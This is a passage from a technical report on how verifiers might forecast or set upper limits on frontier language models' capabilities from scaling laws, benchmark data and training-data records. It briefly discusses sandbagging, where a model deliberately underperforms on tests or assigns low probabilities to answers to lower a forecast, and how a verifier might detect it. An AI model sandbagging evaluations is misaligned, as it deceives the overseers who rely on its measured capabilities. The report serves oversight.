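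Suppose a verifier used the losses of OpenAI's models on code to build a curve for predicting common-sense scores, then applied it to a model from a company that trains on less code. That model would have a high loss on code regardless of its common sense, so the verifier would underestimate its common-sense score. Measuring the loss on text close to the task, or on the task's own answers, would be safer.

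Scores on the same test can follow a trend in one laboratory but not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second project that used ten of the same tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second, which offered the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A verifier comparing models on a test should therefore keep its wording, number of answer choices and scoring the same.

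Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement may remove some of these problems, as better methods once made neural networks easier to train. For now, they recommend checking that a trend exists for each task and setting before relying on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes scaling laws in general as empirical regularities, not guarantees, that may break down with more compute or data than have been used so far.

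### Why wrong answers make accuracy hard to predict

The way multiple-choice tests work is one reason task scores are hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the calculation from loss to accuracy to find where predictability disappears.

A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text, so the probabilities of the four listed answers need not add up to 1. Scoring a question takes three steps:

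1. Find the probability of the correct answer. Its negative logarithm is the loss.
2. Divide that probability by the total for the four listed answers. This gives the correct answer's share.
3. Mark the question as right if no other listed answer has a larger share.

Here are invented figures for three models answering the same question.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
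| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss on the correct answer falls steadily and predictably. The result goes from right to wrong and back to right because the medium model has learned that one of the wrong answers is plausible but has not yet learned why it is wrong. The probability of the correct answer is therefore not enough to predict the result. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 is right if it spreads the other 0.60 evenly over the three wrong answers, but wrong if it puts all of it on one.

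Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed answers, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which is smoother than right-or-wrong scoring, did not restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

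These swings don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions. When a model moves probability from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to the correct answer in probability. The average probability of wrong answers is therefore a poor predictor of how many questions the model will get right.

Bhagia and colleagues nevertheless predicted MMLU scores to within a point from the loss on correct answers alone. This may have worked because their small and large models shared a design and training data, so the balance between right and wrong answers may have shifted in the same way across them. There is less reason to expect this with models from several families, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' study.

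To address this, Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that also took the wrong answers into account. It made the second step somewhat more accurate on average, but the overall forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model improved on four tests and got worse on four. The error on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. The new loss varied over such a narrow range that small errors in predicting it became large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, where each question has two options, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

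Schaeffer and colleagues suggest separately predicting the probability of each wrong answer to each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives some hope for this approach. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Predictors that learn from past training runs

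In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how a language model's scores will develop, rather than assuming a formula. The network learned from 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tests. Its inputs are the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text.

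The network's average error over the 66 tests was 1.99 points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for a logistic law (a sigmoid from loss to accuracy). The logistic law did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The network also did well on tests it had never seen, and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The logistic law's error was about four times as high on new model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

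Most of the improvement came from the early scores. A version of the network that received no loss data achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. The token-by-token losses accounted for the rest, and the average loss added nothing useful. This weakens the case for using a single loss figure to summarize what a model can do, since the figure may add little once a verifier has a series of test scores from the same run.

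The network also predicts a range for each score. In tests, its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the scores. These ranges are useful to a verifier who wants an upper bound, although the highest percentile the network predicts is the 90th, not the 98th. It was trained on runs of models with at most a billion parameters, and the largest model it was tested on had 12 billion. It has predicted scores only on tests with a fixed set of answers, not on tasks such as writing a working exploit.

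### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure a model's predictions on worked solutions instead of ordinary text. The model reads an expert's solution to a problem without generating anything, and the researchers record how well it predicts each token. They use ten measures, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely guesses and how uncertain the model was. They combine each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more influence, which produces 80 metrics.

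A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the right steps. Its test score would be zero, but measures of that recognition could already be improving. Such measures address the problem that OpenAI avoided by leaving out the hardest HumanEval questions.

In one experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They learned how to combine the metrics from four tests, then used that combination to rank the models on two others. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36, which is partly explained by the different kinds of post-training the models had undergone.

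In a second experiment, the researchers made forecasts within a single run, the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute.

Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. The new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On ARC-Easy, their forecast was off by 4.9 points, while the loss-based forecast was off by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, theirs was off by 6.9 points, while the compute-based forecast was almost exact. All ten forecasts are also for one model, so they are little evidence of how well the method would work on another.

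### What a verifier would need

| Method | What it needs | What a verifier may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, from small models | A ladder of small models with the same design and data, scored on the test | The small models, or proof that the developer trained them properly |
| Two steps, for answers by letter | Checkpoints from the first quarter or half of the large run | Access to checkpoints |
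| Direct law from compute | Compute and scores for comparable models | Scores from models trained in the same way |
| Neural predictor | Test scores from the first fifth of the run, token losses, and many completed runs to learn from | Checkpoints, and public runs near the scale of frontier models |
| Expert solutions | The model's token probabilities, expert solutions, and scores of other models to choose the metrics | Token probabilities, and solutions to tasks that no expert can do |

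A developer that uses scaling laws to plan its large runs will already have some small models. The verifier can ask it to keep them and score them on tests the verifier chooses. The developer then has a reason to train the larger of these models badly, which would make the trend look shallower and lower the forecast. Re-running segments of their training is a practical defence because small runs take little compute to repeat. Bhagia and colleagues' entire ladder of small models took less than 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

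A verifier with a genuine pretraining checkpoint of the large model can skip the first curve and measure the task loss directly. In Bhagia and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average relative error from 5.2% to 3.7%, and the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 7.6%. The model only assigns probabilities to given answers, so it has less opportunity to underperform than in a test where it acts. A developer could still train a model to assign low probabilities to certain answers, so the checkpoint should come from a run that the verifier has authenticated.

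For dangerous skills, expert solutions are the hardest item on the list to obtain. A complete set of solutions for building a weapon would itself be dangerous, and undiscovered types of security flaw pose the same problem here as for fine-tuning. The verifier might use harmless tasks that require similar skills, but it would need evidence that performance on the two kinds of task improves together.

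The verifier should test any method it uses on a model whose score is known. It can leave out the largest of the small models, forecast that model's score from the others, and measure the error. The real forecast will usually extrapolate further than this test, so the test error is more likely to be too small a margin than too large. There are also too few published forecasts to set a 98% bound. Bhagia and colleagues' main results contain 16 forecasts for two models, and the worst was off by 11 points. An error that occurs once in fifty forecasts could easily be larger.

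These forecasts mostly cover pretrained models on tests with fixed answers, so they leave out much of what reasoning training and tools can add. They also depend on small models that many developers will never share. A verifier without access to those models can use the published scores of other companies' models to estimate the highest score that a given amount of compute is likely to produce, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does.

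## Estimating an upper limit from other developers' models

Thousands of public models have known scores, and outsiders can work out the training compute of many of them. A verifier can use these figures to estimate what a new model might achieve, even if its developer shares no small models. But developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute. Researchers have either estimated each developer's efficiency, or ignored the differences and looked at the highest scores models have reached with a given amount of compute.

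### A few dimensions behind many scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimated efficiency from existing models instead of training new ones, a method they call observational scaling. They used about 100 public models, including 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family is a series of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each pretrained model's scores on eight common benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

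Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the eight scores overlap a great deal. Principal component analysis, a standard way to remove the overlap, finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first combination, roughly an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mainly reflect reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

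The method assumes three relationships:

benchmark score ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β · S + α

S is a model's position on the three dimensions, C is its training compute, and p is its score on a more complex task, such as the share of jobs an agent completes. Only the constants θ and ν differ between families, and they describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. Within each family, the main dimension of S rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

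Suppose S has one dimension, with S = log₁₀ C − 22 in family A and S = log₁₀ C − 21.5 in the more efficient family B. On some agent task, the fraction p of jobs that a model completes is given by ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2S − 4. With 10^24 FLOP, a model from family A has S = 2.0 and completes 50% of the jobs, while a model from family B has S = 2.5 and completes 73%. A family A model would need 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to match the family B model. Ruan and colleagues use this conversion to express every model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, a form of effective compute.

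To apply the compute equation, a verifier needs at least two earlier models from the same family, and the developer must not have changed its methods much since. Estimates for a new family can go wrong. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, look unusually efficient, probably because the count of their training compute leaves out the compute used to generate their synthetic training data with other models.

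The verifier can calculate S from the model's own benchmark scores, as Ruan and colleagues do for their predictions, instead of from the compute equation. But the forecast then depends on tests again, so a model that deliberately did badly on the simple benchmarks would also get a low forecast for the complex task. If the verifier can calculate S both ways, a test-based value far below the compute-based value is a reason to suspect sandbagging.

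### Predicting how well agents will do

Agent benchmarks test whether a model can complete a task over many steps, using tools and responding to what happens, which is closer to what worries a verifier than answering multiple-choice questions. Ruan and colleagues tried to predict models' scores on two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from their scores on seven simple benchmarks. They set aside the top 10% of models on each collection (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted their equations to the rest.

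The predictions were accurate, even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10 points lower. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits. The accuracy is encouraging, but there were only three predictions about two models. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the compute for either model, so the experiment could not show whether compute would have predicted the same scores.

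The researchers also published some of their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The formulas predicted performance well on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, as expected when model families differ in efficiency.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the best score any model would reach, rather than a particular model's score. They compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predicted the benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, either the first principal component from a principal component analysis or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two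 answers.

The methods were tested on 38 models, divided into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the earlier groups and then used to forecast the best scores in the next group. The table gives the typical forecast error in points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

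The two most accurate forecasts were based on release date, probably because newer models benefit from better methods as well as more compute. A verifier who knows a model's compute should therefore also consider its release date. But the ranking of the forecasting methods is uncertain, because each group contained few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. Even the best forecasting method typically missed by 8 points over these short periods, and a verifier may need to forecast further ahead.

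### The SWE-bench forecast and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems reported by users of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests.

They made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best public ones, because the scaffold greatly affects performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

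The best agents did worse than forecast. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the record at 80.9% on 23 February. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, that their forecast might be too low, because it did not allow for models that reason at length before answering.

Simple agents did better than forecast. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard that runs every model in the same basic loop with a command line. GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scored 59.9% there, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The loop is not identical to Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold, but a small model had already passed the score they expected from the best models. This is the more worrying error for a verifier, because a limit based on simple agents would have been too low.

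The benchmark's faults make it hard to say how wrong the forecast for the best agents was. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark). Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. If no agent could solve the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, whereas the forecast assumed that scores could rise to 100%.

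Models did solve some of the faulty problems, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes that described the required change. OpenAI checked three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. If the record holder also solved 31 of the 82 faulty problems, it solved about 89% of the other 418. That is close to the forecast of 87%, but leaked answers may have inflated the 89% too.

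The scores also depend on who runs the test. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits in February 2026, models' scores improved significantly. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that work that passes is not always good enough to use, based on reviews of models' changes by four maintainers of three of the projects. Problems like these would also affect any upper limit that a verifier set using the benchmark scores.

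### Fitting a capability boundary

Both earlier methods give point forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and colleagues, instead estimates an upper limit, the 98% capability boundary, as a function of pretraining compute.

The study used about 5,000 models that already had scores on a public leaderboard and more than 2,000 others that the researchers tested themselves. All the models they tested, and most of those from the leaderboard, have open weights. Many are versions of the same base model, post-trained in different ways by different people. For instance, more than 600 are based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Versions of the same base model share the same pretraining compute, so the differences between their scores show how much post-training can achieve.

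Ordinary regression would draw a curve through the middle of the scores. Quantile regression can draw one near the top by penalising errors unequally:

penalty = 0.98 × (score − boundary), if the score is above the boundary

penalty = 0.02 × (boundary − score), if the score is below it

Suppose the boundary is at 60. A model that scores 70 adds 9.8 to the total penalty, and one that scores 50 adds 0.2. The first penalty is 49 times the second, which matches the ratio of harms that justifies a 98% bound. With 100 models, raising the boundary by a point reduces the total whenever more than two models are above it, so the best position leaves two above and 98 below.

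Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smoothed version of this penalty and assume that the boundary is a sigmoid:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and b determine where it rises and how steeply. The value of b must be at least zero, so the boundary cannot fall as compute increases. With the invented values y₀ = 0.25, L = 0.60, a = −50 and b = 2, the boundary is 32% at 10^24 FLOP, 55% at 10^25 and 78% at 10^26.

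Taking the highest score at each level of compute would be simpler, but the highest of 600 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 20, even if the models are no better overall. A single odd result can also determine the maximum. One model built on the smallest Llama 3.2 scored 83% on a reasoning test called BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on it scored 36%. The first model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its maker tuned it for benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate. The 98th percentile is largely unaffected by such results, which is reasonable if they come from leaked answers but dangerous if one of them reflects a real advance.

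Using all the available leaderboard results, they estimated these boundaries for 10^24 FLOP:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 54% |
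| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

These figures describe the models used to fit the curves, so they are not in themselves evidence that the method can predict anything.

### Testing the boundary on later models

To test whether a boundary would hold for new models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods. The first covered everything up to June 2024, and the other three covered three months each, with the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it. This share, called the coverage, should be 98%.

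On four of the six benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), coverage was within 2 points of the 98% target. This is a weak standard, because coverage of 96% would meet it even though 4% of models would exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. A useless boundary of 100% on every test would also meet it, since coverage can never be more than 2 points above the target.

A fairer test must also penalise a boundary for being too high, as the fitting penalty does. The sigmoid did about 21% better on this test, for later models, than a flat boundary that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps, but much of the boundary's accuracy comes from knowing how well recent models do. A more flexible curve did no better than the sigmoid.

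Zhang and colleagues also ran their own tests on models released between April 2024 and March 2026, which allowed a check over a longer period. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard generally stayed above the best scores in these tests, with mathematics the main exception.

These results don't show that a verifier can extend a boundary to larger models. In the tests from one period to the next, Zhang and colleagues considered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model in their collection, took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a frontier model may take ten times as much or more. They also found that a sigmoid fit the GPQA scores of closed frontier models with known compute well. That supports the shape of the curve, but they did not test it on later frontier models.

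A small agency could keep its boundaries up to date without testing thousands of models. Zhang and colleagues devised a way to choose the most informative models, favouring a spread of compute levels. Their method produced nearly the same boundaries at about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and at about 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### The mathematics boundary kept rising

On MATH Level 5, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than they should have, especially just after the earliest period. Instruction-following showed a similar but smaller change. To measure the drift, Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary as a function of model size and release date. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the boundary in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%.

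Part of this rise comes from compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. A model with 13 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens. But the boundary in mathematics also moved in the period tests, which compare models with the same compute. It moved mainly among the models with the most compute. The 54% in the table combines results from several years and is probably much too low for a model of that size built with the latest methods.

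The scores of pretrained models suggest which boundaries are likely to move. On MMLU-Pro, these models already score close to the boundary, so post-training adds little. In mathematics and instruction-following, they score far below it, and better post-training can raise the best results without more pretraining compute. A verifier could make the same comparison for a test of hacking. If post-training makes a large difference, the verifier should expect the boundary to move, fit it only to recent models, and add a margin for the time since those models were released.

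### Why a boundary cannot rule out a new recipe

A capability boundary summarises what developers have achieved with the methods they have tried. It does not follow from any law about what is possible with a given amount of compute. If a developer finds a better training method, its next model can exceed the boundary by any amount.

The losses reported for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 suggest that they started from similar pretrained models, but o1 scored far higher after reasoning training. An upper limit estimated from pretraining compute before o1 existed would have been about the same for both.

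Zhang and colleagues note that a new method would show up as too many models above the boundary in the next period, and that the verifier should then fit a new boundary. But detecting the change takes time. If 20 new models come out, each with the intended 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, there is a 33% chance that at least one will exceed it, so a single case proves little. Three or more would be good evidence that something had changed, because the chance of that is only 0.7%. By then, however, the verifier might already have cleared several models using the old boundary.

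A verifier who also has the developer's records can look for new methods directly. If the run settings and post-training logs resemble those of the models used to set the boundary, the verifier has a reason to rely on it. If the developer used a much larger share of its compute for reinforcement learning, or used a kind of training that none of those models had, the boundary is no longer good grounds for clearing the model.

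### What 98% means for one model

The 98% coverage describes a group of models, so it applies to the one model a verifier has to judge only if that model is like a random draw from the group. A frontier model is not, because the group comes from a leaderboard full of amateurs' versions of small open models.

Suppose 1,000 models were trained with the same amount of compute, 50 by leading companies and 950 by amateurs. Twenty of them are above the boundary, so its coverage is 98%. If leading companies made 15 of those 20, the boundary fails for 30% of their models and about 0.5% of the amateurs' models. A verifier inspecting a leading company's model should use the 30% failure rate.

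Testing more skills can also raise the chance that a model exceeds at least one boundary. If a verifier sets a separate 98% boundary for each of six skills, that chance could be as high as 12%, even when every boundary is correct. Coverage also does not measure how far a model exceeds a boundary, so exceeding it by one point counts the same as exceeding it by 40.

The obvious remedy is to compare the new model only with others from leading developers, but there may be too few. If the new model is comparable with n earlier ones, the chance that it will beat them all is 1 / (n + 1). To set a limit this way that the new model has only a 2% chance of exceeding, the verifier needs 49 comparable models. The verifier can combine models with different amounts of compute by fitting a curve, but it must then assume that the curve has the right shape.

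### How little public data there is

The public record falls far short of 49. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public data on 62 important models up to 12 August 2026 to relate training compute to METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Only seven of the models had both figures.

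| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

The sample included no closed model from 2026 with a compute estimate. Costa chose the models for his own analysis, so the percentages would differ in a full count. But a larger sample would probably have similar gaps, because outsiders know the compute of open models and have measured the abilities of closed ones on long tasks, but rarely have both for the same model. With only seven comparable models, the next model would have a one in eight chance of exceeding the highest score so far.

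Guessing the missing compute introduces large errors. The outsider who estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models later revised his figure by a factor of four. On the invented boundary above, raising the compute from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP raises the limit from 55% to 71%. An error of that size would change the limit more than the choice between a sigmoid and any other reasonable curve.

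Old and new scores may not be comparable either. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and Costa compared seven models with results from both versions. When a model's horizon doubled on the old version, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A verifier who joined the two series without correcting for this would see faster progress than either version shows. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference of this kind would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

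Costa points out that developers' private records may be much fuller. A regulator with access to several companies' files could pair each model's verified compute with its test results and fit a boundary without publishing the underlying figures. It could also test open models, whose compute is already known, on long agent tasks. Those tests would fill the empty cell in the table without any developer's cooperation, although the strongest closed models would still be outside the range of the data.

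## Using the record of training data

A verifier who has set an upper limit from other developers' models still has to decide whether to adjust it for particular skills. Compute and pretraining loss give limited help because each is a single number for the whole model. A list of data sources, with the share of each, shows which subjects the developer emphasised.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare models' losses on ordinary text with their losses on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted the relationship between the two losses, so two models that predicted the text equally well could do quite differently on the tests. Changing the model's size or training settings had almost no effect on this relationship, and changing the tokeniser had little. Even replacing the transformer, the standard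 design for language models, with the very different Mamba made only a slight difference.

The models trained for the study had only about 420 million parameters, and the study measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a verifier looking for comparable models should care more about similar data than about similar design.

### Predicting loss from the mixture

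Developers sort their text into domains, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and choose how much of each to use. A data mixing law predicts the loss on each domain from these proportions. *Aioli* tested a common form:

loss on domain i = cᵢ + bᵢ × e^−(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the first domain in the mixture, p₂ the share of the second, and so on. Aᵢ₁ measures how much text from the first domain helps with domain i, and cᵢ and bᵢ are further constants. Researchers find the constants by training small models on different mixtures.

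Suppose that only code helps a model predict code, with c = 0.80, b = 1.20 and A = 6 (invented values).

| Share of code in the data | Predicted loss on code |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 1.69 |
| 20% | 1.16 |
| 40% | 0.91 |

A verifier could use such a law to check the data list. If the developer declares that 5% of the data is code but the checkpoint's loss on code is 1.16, the true share may be nearer 20%, or the model may have learned to program from text listed under another heading. Either possibility would be a reason to re-run part of the training.

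The formula fits well at a fixed model size. Across six data collections, *Aioli* (2024) found that it explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average. A related law in *BiMix* (2024) predicted the loss at the end of training to within 1%, even for the worst domain. But the basic law isn't enough for larger models because it has no term for model size, as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from model size, token count and proportions together.

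### Carrying a fit from one corpus to another

A verifier may have a good scaling law for one body of text (a corpus) and need one for another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a simple relationship between the losses of two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens but from different corpora:

loss on new corpus = E₁ + K × (loss on old corpus − E₀)^κ

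E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors for the old and new corpora, and K and κ are fitted parameters. With invented values of E₀ = 1.80, E₁ = 0.90, K = 0.8 and κ = 1.1, a loss of 2.40 on the old corpus corresponds to 1.36 on the new one.

Researchers trained 528 small models on six corpora, one of them entirely code, and the curves they fitted held for models trained with 20 times as much compute. They could also adapt a scaling law from one corpus to a new one using eight training runs on the new corpus. The adapted laws explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation among all 88 small models trained on the new corpus, compared with 45% to 97.5% for laws fitted to the eight runs alone.

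Forecasts for individual tests were less reliable. The best method for HellaSwag predicted a larger model's loss on the correct answers to within 1.2% on average, but the best method for ARC-Easy was off by 10.2%.

The same experiments give some evidence that omitting a subject from the training data limits a model. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained models on web text with little or no code, further improvements on web text brought smaller and smaller improvements on code. The fitted curves levelled off at a loss on code well above what training on code would achieve. But these floors are extrapolated from small models, and a later round of training on code would remove them.

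### Ranking corpora with small runs

If the developer shares its corpus but no small models, the verifier could train small models on that corpus and compare them with ones trained on public corpora. This works only if the corpus that is better for a small model is also better for a large one. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), several popular methods for choosing data mixtures make the same assumption.

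In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora. They used 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which vary the starting weights and the order of the data. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better average score on ten tests at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

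Comparing the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better large model about 80% of the time. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong, compared with an expected 150 from random guessing. Each small run used about 2% as much compute as a large one. Fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes was no more accurate for the same compute in any of the eight versions tested.

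The results varied widely between tests. Very small models were enough to rank corpora for ARC-Easy, while rankings for BoolQ were little better than chance until the models were nearly full size. On two programming tests, small models' accuracy was useless for ranking, but comparing the probabilities they gave to correct answers identified the better corpus about 80% of the time. Using these probabilities instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics tests.

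Some of the errors are unavoidable, because a different seed could change a large model's score by around two points on most tests, enough to reverse a close comparison. One corpus can also overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size cannot predict. The largest models took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of a run of 10^26, so an 80% success rate at this scale is weak evidence about frontier models. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the test text can reverse a ranking of corpora by loss, so a verifier who ranks them this way must choose the text carefully.

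### Training on material that resembles the test

Developers can raise a model's test scores without leaking any answers, by training it on data that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. A developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

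They tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the training compute, and c is the point at which scores rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of multi-step math problems.

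They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored at chance, improved greatly, and the newer ones improved much less. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

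Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main explanation. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage until the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format. When only older models were given practice, they also gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models.

For a verifier, the scores after practice are the better guide to what a model could do. Each model went through about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice practice three times, for a total of about 90 million, or 0.0045% of the tokens in a pretraining run of 2 trillion. A low score that a developer could raise with so little training should not lower the upper limit on the model's estimated capabilities. If the data list includes a lot of exam-style material, a high exam score is weaker evidence of other skills.

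### What loss predicts after fine-tuning

A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), gave 61 models practice on each of 24 benchmarks. It also measured the models' losses on text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. All the text dated from 2025, after the models were released.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

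| Loss before practice compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores before practice, all models | 0.48 | 74% |
| Test scores after practice, pretrained models | 0.78 | 89% |
| Test scores after practice, instruction-tuned models | 0.51 | 76% |

Pretraining loss is therefore a fairly good guide to how models will rank once all have had the same practice for a test. This fits the view that differences in training data account for much of the mismatch between loss and test scores before that practice. The verifier should measure loss on the pretrained checkpoint, because fine-tuning a model to follow instructions tends to raise its test scores while making it worse at predicting ordinary text.

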